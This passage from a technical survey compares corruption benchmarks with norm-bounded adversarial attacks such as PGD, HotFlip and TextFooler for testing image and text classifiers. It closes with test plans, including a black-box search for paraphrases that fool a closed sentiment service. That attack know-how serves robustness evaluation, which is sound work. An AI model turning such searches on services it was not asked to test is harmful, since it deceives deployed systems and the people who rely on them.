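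The tester can look for more damaging rewrites in two ways. One is to run HotFlip or TextFooler on an open sentiment classifier and submit the resulting reviews to the service. Transfer rates for long film reviews suggest that perhaps one in ten to one in four would also fool the service, though those rates come from 2019 models. The other is to have a language model write many paraphrases of each review and keep those that change the label. Dubrovsky and colleagues used a similar method to find damaging paraphrases without access to the target's internals. With either method, people have to check that any review that fools the service still expresses the original opinion.

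## Which failures each test finds and misses

Standard corruptions and norm-bounded attacks cover almost entirely different changes, most obviously in size. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 has an L2 length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. The L∞ ball that RobustBench uses for ImageNet has a radius of 4/255, so even changing every value by the full 4/255 gives an L2 length of only 6.1. An attack limited to that ball therefore never tests an image with this much noise.

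The ball also contains changes that no corruption program produces. Brightening raises all the pixel values together, so the brightened copies of a photograph lie along a single path through a space of 150,528 dimensions. Fog and snow programs vary more, but their output must look like fog or snow. Changes in most directions within the ball look like faint static, and a gradient-based attack uses one particular model's gradients to choose a direction. Since neither test includes all the changes in the other, any link between their results must come from how classifiers behave.

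Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured how much noise it takes to make an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel an image. When they scaled up random Gaussian noise until the label was wrong, the noise had a median L2 length of 39.0. They then trained a small network to generate the most damaging noise it could, with each pixel's noise independent of the others, and the median fell to 16.2. A gradient-based attack, which can choose the change to every pixel, lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1% with changes limited to an L2 length of 0.12. It broke 45% of the images that the network otherwise got right, with changes over 300 times smaller than the median random noise.

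### The case for a shared cause

Ford and colleagues argue that classifiers' errors on noisy images and on images with small adversarial changes have the same cause. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Let d be the distance from a clean image to the boundary, u the unit vector pointing from the image straight to the boundary, and η Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value of the image.

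Only the part of the noise that points along u can carry the image over the boundary. This part, u·η, is a sum of independent normal variables with weights whose squares add up to 1. It is therefore normal with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The error rate in noise, μ, is the probability that it exceeds d:

$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(u\cdot\eta>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

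With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, this gives the distance of 0.23 from the earlier example.

The length of the noise grows with the number of values, n. The squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ², so the length is about σ√n. With three values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far as the nearest error, and for an ImageNet photograph it is 167 times as far.

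By the formula, a linear classifier is right for every change within RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 only if its error rate in this noise is below Φ(−5), or about three errors in ten million noisy copies.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the medians over groups of 50 images were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

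Individual images can differ much more. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, in an image the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. Errors in noise therefore indicate that small damaging changes exist, but they can't replace the attack as a measure of distance.

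Part of the argument is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If the error rate in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around an image is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this bound when the boundary is flat.

The theorem concerns the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right for every change to a CIFAR-10 image that is shorter than 5.71 and wrong for every longer one. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are beyond that limit and are misclassified. Half of the noisy copies are within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. Real classifiers probably don't behave like this, but the evidence comes from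 measurements by Ford and colleagues, not from the theorem.

The theorem also applies only to Gaussian noise. It doesn't connect errors on foggy images to small changes that cause errors, and it has no obvious counterpart for paraphrases, which aren't drawn from a normal distribution.

### Noise as a check on defences

The link with noise gives testers an easy way to spot gradient masking, since measuring accuracy in noise requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reducing the number of colour levels. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test would have given the developers reason to doubt their results before publishing.

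A defence that works can also fail the check. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that adversarial training had made robust to small L∞ changes.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
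| Pepper noise at a setting of 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The adversarially trained network seems to have learned a cut-off that turns each pixel back into black or white. If the cut-off is 0.5, no change of up to 0.3 can turn a black pixel white, so the network resists any attack with that budget. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is unbounded and pushes about 5% of black pixels past the cut-off. The half-space formula doesn't apply to such a network because its boundary is far from flat.

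A model can also become more stable without becoming robust to attacks. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers later found that it did not increase adversarial robustness, but in the original ImageNet-P experiments it cut the flip probability by 41% on Tiny ImageNet-P, a version with smaller images. A tester who relied on that figure would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked against attacks. If a defence does not improve robustness to noise, the tester should check for masked gradients, but an improvement does not show that the defence works against attacks.

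### Where the two kinds of robustness come apart

If the half-space account is right, adversarial training should also improve accuracy on noisy images. It does on CIFAR-10-C, but it reduces accuracy on some other corruptions. The table gives some of the accuracies that Ford and colleagues measured, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise, σ = 0.1 |
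|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of the 15 corruptions they compared | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

At the highest severity level, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the contrast corruption and from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog. At the lowest level of contrast change, it lowered accuracy by only 8 points, about as much as on clean images. The losses of more than 30 points don't show up in the average, which rose by 4.6 points. A gradient-based attack wouldn't have revealed them either, because the same training improves the score under attack.

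On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered even the average accuracy, from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. Much of this drop reflects lower accuracy in general, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary one, so corruptions did only slightly more damage in relative terms.

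Rusak and colleagues' averages with and without the three noise corruptions imply that the ResNet-152's accuracy fell by about 2 points on the noise corruptions and by 12 points on the other 12. An AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, gained 1.1 points of accuracy overall. Its accuracy on the noise corruptions rose from about 10% to about 19%, while its accuracy on the others fell slightly.

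Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on ten perturbations. They measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

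The mean score was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for four adversarially trained ones, because large gains and losses in individual scores cancelled out. Training on PGD examples raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95 under Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 under reduced contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted images.

That balance depends on which perturbations the benchmark includes. Laugros and colleagues kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on any one noise or blur also protected the network from the others. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. Weighting their figures the same way would give 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one. Their results therefore show only that an average over corruptions can hide a strong relationship between the two kinds of robustness,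 not that the two are independent.

They give stronger evidence that a model could do very well on the perturbation benchmark and still fail on almost every image under attack. A network they trained on all ten perturbations had a mean score of 0.97 on them, but only 0.02 under a white-box FGSM attack, the same as the ordinary network.

Rusak and colleagues found that training with noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1% under an L∞ budget of 0.001. But this budget is about a sixteenth of RobustBench's 4/255, and Laugros and colleagues used budgets of 0.005 to 0.05 on the same pixel scale. The two results are compatible, since noise training may move the nearest errors a little farther away, but not far enough for the model to withstand attacks with ordinary budgets.

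### Why the studies disagree

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suspected that earlier studies had used models trained with perturbation budgets that were too large. These were published models, whose developers had chosen the budgets to resist attacks. The table compares results from several studies.

| Study | Test set | Training budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
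|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | L∞, 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | L∞, 8/255 | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | L∞, 1/255 | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | L2, 0.1 | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-C, 100 classes | L2, chosen by search | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | L∞, published model | 39.2% | 29.1% |

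The size of the perturbation budget makes a large difference. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, reducing it from 8/255 to 1/255 turned a small loss into a gain of 8 points. They explain that a larger budget lowers clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. The choice of norm matters less. When each used its best budget, L2 training was 0.7 points ahead of L∞ training on both datasets.

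The gain also depends on the dataset. The best gain was almost 9 points on CIFAR-10-C but less than 1 on the 100 ImageNet classes, so the CIFAR-10 result is a poor guide to larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues also chose the budget using the 15 test corruptions. They got the same results with the spare corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues pointed out that these are similar to the test set.

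Adversarial training with an L2 budget of only 0.1 helps on CIFAR-10-C, although the corruptions there are about ten times as long. Kireev and colleagues explain part of this effect by comparing adversarial training with noise training. Noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8 on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, so a network trained only on noisy images learns to handle changes of about that length. They found that such a network had a higher loss on both weaker and stronger noise than on the noise it was trained on. Adversarial training instead penalises the worst change of any size within the budget.

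Training on noisy images can make a network overfit to the noise level used. Mixing in clean images largely solved this problem. Adding noise with a σ of 0.1 to half of the training images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. A corruption test at a single severity level could miss this overfitting, because the network may do well at exactly that level.

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, by Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), has the clearest comparison of the two tests on the same models. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of L∞ budgets. These are their results for ResNet-18, with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

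| Training budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 19.4% | 82.0% |
| 4/255 | 36.2% | 80.2% |
| 8/255 | 48.8% | 75.5% |
| 12/255 | 52.5% | 69.4% |

PGD and CIFAR-10-C rank the four models in exactly opposite orders, so a developer who selects the model with the best score on one test will choose the worst on the other. Lost clean accuracy may not fully explain this, because Sridhar and colleagues describe their models' clean accuracies as similar, at around 85%.

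All four models still do better on CIFAR-10-C than the ordinary ResNet-18 in the same study, which scored 66.0%. That comparison depends heavily on how well the ordinary model was trained. Sridhar and colleagues report 58.5% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while Ford and colleagues report 76.3% for a network of nearly the same design. When Sridhar and colleagues trained their network adversarially at 8/255, it scored 76.7%, which is 18 points above their own baseline but only 0.4 points above the one from Ford and colleagues.

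### Image frequencies

The type of corruption explains much of what remains. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, as in the shading of a sky. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, as in sharp edges and static. Noise adds high-frequency patterns and blur removes them, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

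*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) measured how sensitive networks are to changes at each frequency. An ordinary network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. The paper concludes that both methods lead a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on low-frequency information. Such a network loses less accuracy than an ordinary one when noise or blur damages fine detail, but more when fog changes the broad pattern it relies on.

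This fits the gains and losses in the table from Ford and colleagues, though brightness is a partial exception. A brightness change is also low-frequency, but adversarial training lowered accuracy there by only 7 points, about as much as on clean images. Fog and contrast changes make the differences within the picture fainter, which brightening doesn't do.

The training budget could explain why faint differences are a problem. Suppose a dog's ear is 0.20 darker than its background, and a contrast change shrinks all differences to a tenth, leaving the ear only 0.02 darker. A network trained to give the same answer for any change of up to 8/255, or 0.031, has learned to disregard differences of this size. This explanation is inferred from the training method and has not been measured. It would also explain why most of the losses occur at the highest severity levels. Smaller budgets should reduce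 the problem but not remove it, since Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on fog and contrast fell even with their small L2 budget.

The frequency account doesn't provide a simple remedy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that Yin and colleagues trained on images with random low-frequency changes, which should help in fog under that account, but performance in fog got worse. Natural images consist mostly of low-frequency patterns, so randomly changing those patterns destroys much of what makes the images look natural.

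### Recent comparisons

Few recent studies run both tests on the same image models, and those that do are narrow in scope. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares several networks trained with little data on medical images. The table gives the share of clean performance that two of these networks kept.

| Network | Common corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
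| ABMIL | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

A hospital that ran only the corruption test would have judged both models robust, although both lose at least 70% of their performance under PGD. ABMIL keeps a larger share of its clean performance in every column, but it starts from a lower clean score on most of the datasets. By average rank on absolute performance, ZACH-ViT came first on clean images, common corruptions and FGSM, and second under PGD. Whether performance is reported as a share of the clean score or as an absolute score can therefore affect the comparison as much as the choice of test.

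*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C. Its new method beats the runner-up, standard adversarial training, by 0.57 points. Because the models compared were all adversarially trained, the result doesn't show whether adversarial training helps or hurts on corruptions.

Newer designs remain vulnerable to attacks. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked ConvNeXt-L, a large network from 2022, on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4% under FGSM, a one-step attack, and to 8.4% under PGD, which takes many steps, so a one-step attack can miss most of the failures that a stronger one finds. The L∞ budget was 0.1, more than six times RobustBench's, so the result doesn't show how the network would do under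 the usual test.

There is less evidence on transfer for text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that search for documents (retrievers), sort the results by relevance (rerankers) and score a language model's answers (reward models). Training against PGD with larger budgets tended to make these models more robust to attacks that alter words. Training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects, and it could make rerankers less robust to HotFlip and to simpler manipulations.

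Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, looked at transfer in the opposite direction, from training on continuous changes to robustness against real paraphrases. Their method searches for a damaging change to a language model's internal representation of a prompt, under a constraint meant to preserve the meaning, and trains the model on it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the model's win rate on the worst wording of each prompt by 0.5 to 4 points. So this kind of training can help with paraphrases, but the gain is small and depends on the constraint on meaning. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska got inconsistent results from training on plain norm balls, which lack that constraint.

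### Failures by test

Benchmarks also miss failures caused by changes they don't include. Laugros and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C has no rotations, shifts or covered objects. Norm-bounded attacks generally leave these out too. The table lists the main kinds of failure and what each test can reveal about them.

| Failure | Prepared corruptions or rewrites | Norm-bounded gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
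| Errors in heavy fog or at low contrast | Found, if the test includes high severity levels and reports each corruption | Missed, and training against the attack can make them worse |
| Errors in noise or blur | Found | Not tested directly, though training against the attack often reduces them |
| A tiny, precise change that causes an error | Almost always missed | Found, if the attack is strong enough |
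| Masked gradients | No gain in Gaussian noise is a warning sign | Missed, unless the tester adds checks or adapts the attack |
| Overfitting to one strength of noise | Found only with several severity levels | Not tested directly |
| Errors after a rotation or shift, or when something covers the object | Missed by ImageNet-C, found by sets that include these changes | Missed |
| A different answer to a paraphrased question | Found, if the rewrites keep the correct answer | Missed |
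| Failure to follow a change in meaning, such as negation | Found only if the rewrites come with new correct answers | Missed |
| An error after one well-chosen swap of a letter or word | Found only by luck | Missed, though gradients can help a separate search for such swaps |
| Errors under a large change that nobody thought to include | Missed | Missed |

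## Choosing, combining and reporting the tests

The choice of test depends mainly on whether anyone will pick inputs to make the model fail. If someone will, worst-case performance matters more than average accuracy, which is usually enough otherwise. Rare failures can still matter without an opponent. A classifier that fails on 0.1% of a million photographs makes 1,000 errors. If that happens every day, it is fine for sorting holiday pictures but may not be for spotting pedestrians.

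If there is an attacker, the tester also has to decide what the attacker can change, such as every pixel of a file or only the scene in front of a camera.

| Situation | Main test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A camera in bad weather | Corruptions at several severity levels | Average accuracy under those simulated conditions |
| An opponent who uploads image files | A norm-bounded gradient attack, and a search over crops, rotations and colours | These searches found few failures |
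| An opponent in front of a camera | A search over angles, lighting and covered areas | The same, for those changes only |
| Ordinary people writing reviews | Prepared rewrites with checked answers | Average accuracy on those kinds of rewrite |
| Someone rewording a review to fool the service | A search among rewrites, with people checking each success | The search found few valid failures |

The tester's access to the model limits the claim, since a failed black-box attack is weak evidence of robustness against an opponent who has the weights. Writing down the claim before testing helps the tester choose the right test. For example, a corruption test and a margin of error are needed to claim that a classifier is right on at least 70% of photographs in simulated fog up to level 3. The claim that no change within 4/255 alters the answer needs a proof, because an attack can only refute it.

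### Searching for the worst nameable change

Several rows of the table call for a search among changes that people can name. The simplest example is Engstrom and colleagues' search over rotations and shifts. Each change combines one of 31 angles with one of five horizontal shifts and one of five vertical shifts. This grid gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each photograph, and the program can try them all.

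They compared this grid search with two methods that need less computation. One draws ten random changes and keeps the worst, and the other runs 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters instead of the pixels. The table shows the accuracy of their ordinary classifiers.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random change | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
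| Worst of ten random changes | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| All 775 changes | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search does about as much damage as a single random change, and ten random tries do far more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks. A search that only climbs stops at the nearest one.

A rotation can also push part of the object out of the frame, which would excuse some of the errors. Adding a black border around each image prevents this loss, but the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier trained on the bordered images still fell from 73.60% to 15.38% under the grid search.

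A complete search finds the exact worst case among the listed changes, so the strength of the attack isn't in doubt. However, it doesn't test values between the listed ones. The angles in this grid are 2° apart and the shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, so a classifier could be right at 10° and 12° but wrong at 11°. This is plausible because the angles that fool a classifier don't form one continuous range. The grid result is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy over the full range of angles and shifts.

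One way to estimate how much a coarse grid misses is to test some of the images on a finer one. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that accuracy was only slightly lower on a grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts than on a coarser grid. The coarser grid therefore seems to miss little for these transformations.

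Some sets of changes are small enough to test in full. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator with 15 on-off features for pictures of birds. There are 4,943 ways to flip between one and five of these features, so a tester could try every combination, though the researchers sampled flips at random. Flipping a feature may turn one species into another, so a changed answer isn't always an error.

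The same generator also allows continuous changes, which no list can exhaust. For these, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer can't change within a distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

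With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.13. The guarantee covers every perturbation within this radius, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

### When gradients help after all

Grids become impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten values each for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation make 100,000 combinations per image, or 12 million if the order of the five changes matters. A snow program that sets the brightness of each flake separately may have thousands of parameters.

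Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built 19 gradient-based attacks. Each is a differentiable program A(x, δ) that alters image x according to parameters δ. In the snow attack, δ sets the intensity of the flakes, and in the elastic attack it sets how far each part of the image moves. PGD then searches for the most damaging δ, as in the usual norm-bounded search, but the norm limits the program's parameters instead of the change to the pixels.

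Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight of the attacks: JPEG, elastic, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel, snow and Gabor noise. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight at a medium budget:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A).$$

Here the gradient search was far more effective, cutting UA2 to 7.2%, while a random search with 1,000 tries per image left it at 74.1%. The reversal is probably due to the number of parameters. Ten random tries cover three parameters fairly well, but random changes to thousands of parameters mostly cancel out, as they do for pixels.

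The benchmark also shows how much the search can change a ranking. The table compares five versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on the same eight kinds of change with and without the search.

| Training | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy without the search | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, L∞, 8/255 | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
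| Adversarial, L2, budget of 5 | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Without the search, the same models do well on the eight changes as on ImageNet-C, but adding the search moves the two adversarially trained models from the bottom to the top. So readers can't tell which kind of robustness a test measured from the name of the change ("snow") alone.

In the first version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give a visual example in which optimised snowflakes are fainter than those in random heavy snow but do more damage. They also show that testing at one budget isn't enough, because a network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist the elastic attack at small budgets but failed at large ones.

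UA2 averages accuracy over attacks, so it overstates accuracy against an attacker who can choose among them. DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, has the highest UA2 in the study's main comparison, at 27.7%. But its accuracy under the snow attack alone is 14.2%, so it can classify at most 14.2% of images correctly under every one of the eight attacks.

DINOv2's UA2 score may also be too high because the eight attacks in UA2 use plain PGD, and stronger versions might lower it. Under plain PGD with an L∞ budget, DINOv2 kept 16.7% accuracy at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Accuracy that hardly changes when the budget quadruples suggests that the attack is failing, and two of AutoAttack's components reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget.

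To check the labels, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to identify the object in each image from a list. Participants were right on 91.2% of attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. For the glitch attack, they were right on only 80.2% and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous, which is a reason to read the glitch scores more cautiously than the others.

### Several changes at once

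An opponent may also be able to combine changes. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, apply five changes in sequence: hue shifts of any size, saturation and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.3, brightness shifts of up to 0.2, and rotations of up to 10°. They use a gradient search to set the strength of each change and a second search to look for the most damaging order.

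The order matters a good deal. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy scored 63.5% when the order was random and 47.8% when the program chose it. A network of the same design trained against L∞ attacks did worse, scoring 44.4% and 25.1%. These scores may be too high because the program uses gradients to search for the rotation, and this method missed most failures in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. The smaller range of angles probably reduces the problem.

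*CARBEN* (2022), a leaderboard for such attacks, lists these results for two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | The five changes together | The five changes and an L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ attacks | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| Against combined changes | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |

A buyer who looked only at AutoAttack would pick the first network, although the second is four times as accurate under the five changes. The last column shows why separate tests aren't enough when an opponent can combine attacks. The second network's accuracy could be as high as 20.94% if the opponent had to choose one of the two attacks for each image, but it falls to 11.65% when the opponent can use both. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that the damage from rotations and L∞ attacks is roughly additive.

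Tests that change hue need a separate check that the images still match their labels. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), a hue attack lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 50.9%, while attacks on the other four properties each lowered it by less than 8 points. But an unrestricted hue change can give a lemon the colour of an orange, and both fruits are ImageNet categories, so some of the 25-point drop may come from images whose correct label is no longer obvious.

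If the program that makes the changes isn't differentiable, a genetic algorithm can search for damaging changes without gradients. It tries many sequences of changes, keeps the most damaging ones, and varies and recombines them. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, used one on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell to 6.4%, compared with 8.5% under their strongest gradient attack.

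Mzoughi and colleagues limited the damage to an image by requiring a PSNR of at least 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is loose, since changing every value by 8/255 gives about 30 decibels. Anyone who rotates a street scene also has to rotate the map of correct labels, but the condition they state compares the output with the original map.

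### Changes made through an image generator

Hand-written programs cover only the changes somebody thought of. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) instead altered the intermediate values inside BigGAN, a network that generates images of ImageNet categories. They used a gradient search to find an alteration that produces a chosen wrong label, starting with a tight limit on its size and relaxing the limit until the search succeeded. A person then checked that the picture still showed the original object. In one example, the altered image shows a volcano with a darker sky and flowing lava, and the classifier labels it a goldfish.

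The generator's early layers control broad features such as shape, and its late layers control fine ones such as texture. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool each classifier, so higher numbers mean more robustness. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 7.4 |
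| ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks | 36 | 33 | 141 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 24 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on pixels is counterproductive for such changes. Their figures support this only for broad features, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fails at alterations about a third as large as those the ordinary one withstands. For fine features, the trained model withstands alterations 19 times as large as the ordinary one does, and it also withstands much larger alterations when all layers are free to vary.

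A generator test can find failures that no list of changes would reveal. But it uses generated pictures rather than the tester's own photographs, and users can't easily interpret the size of an alteration. It's better for finding weaknesses than for deciding whether a model passes. The tester can then describe a weakness as a specific, named change and measure its effect.

### A plan for the image classifier

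Suppose the tester has the classifier's weights and a processor that classifies 1,000 images per second. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so one gradient step takes about as long as three classifications. The times below exclude the time needed to make the altered images.

| Test | Images | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet-C grid | 50,000 in each of 75 cells | 3.75 million forward passes | 63 minutes |
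| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 5,000 | 500,000 forward and backward passes | 25 minutes |
| All 775 rotations and shifts | 5,000 | Up to 3.9 million forward passes | 65 minutes |
| The eight attacks of ImageNet-UA | 5,000 | 3.7 million forward and backward passes | 3.1 hours |
| Square Attack, on 3,000 images that survived PGD | 3,000 | Up to 15 million forward passes | 4.2 hours |

The PGD run takes the least time of the five, although attacks are commonly thought to be slower than corruption tests. Making the attack trustworthy takes longer, since ten restarts take up to four hours and a defence with unusual parts may need days of a specialist's time.

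For a camera that has to handle weather but not attackers, the tester can run the ImageNet-C grid and the rotation search, and report each corruption separately. A single PGD run is optional, and a low score on it isn't a reason to reject the model. For an upload filter, the tester runs PGD first, which takes 25 minutes. If accuracy is already close to zero, the tester can stop there, because stronger attacks can't raise it. If accuracy is high, the tester continues with AutoAttack, the rotation search and a combined attack.

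The tester can save time on the corruption grid by using 5,000 photographs per cell. This cuts the work to 375,000 forward passes, or about six minutes, and widens the margin of error at 80% accuracy to 1.1 points. That is precise enough for most decisions, but not for choosing between two models with similar accuracy.

People should look at a sample of the images. If three people each judge 20 images from each of the 75 cells, they will make 4,500 judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues paid $0.05 per label, with each label taking about four seconds, so at that rate the check would cost roughly $225. Twenty images are too few to estimate a percentage accurately, but enough to spot a cell in which most objects have disappeared.

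### A plan for the closed language service

Here the tester sees only the labels the service returns. The plan starts with 1,000 reviews of at least 20 words each, so that typos can affect as few as 5% of the words in any review.

| Rewrite | Versions per review | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in 5, 10 and 20% of words | 3 | Unchanged |
| Simulated scanning errors at three probabilities | 3 | Unchanged |
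| Synonyms for one word and for two | 2 | Unchanged |
| Back-translation through two languages | 2 | Unchanged |
| Irrelevant text at the end | 1 | Unchanged |
| Reversed opinion | 1 | Opposite |

The 12 versions require 12,000 queries. The tester also submits the originals three times, at the start, middle and end, which adds 3,000. By comparing these three rounds, the tester can measure how much the service's answers vary when the text stays the same. A sudden shift between two rounds may mean that the company has replaced the model.

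The tester can then search for damaging paraphrases by having a language model write 50 paraphrases of each of 200 reviews and submitting all 10,000. This brings the whole plan to 25,000 queries, which take about 42 minutes at ten per second.

The human checks take much longer. Three people label 100 texts from each of the 12 versions, which makes 3,600 judgments. At 30 seconds each, that takes 30 hours and costs $1,350 at Kaufmann and colleagues' rate, which works out to $45 per hour. The three people also have to check every paraphrase the tester wants to count as a failure. Checking one paraphrase of each of the 200 reviews adds 600 judgments, or five hours.

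The checks make it possible to correct the scores. Let m be the share of rewritten texts on which the service matches the answer key, and v the share for which the key is still right. The service's true accuracy on the valid texts then lies between

$$\frac{m-(1-v)}{v}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m}{v},$$

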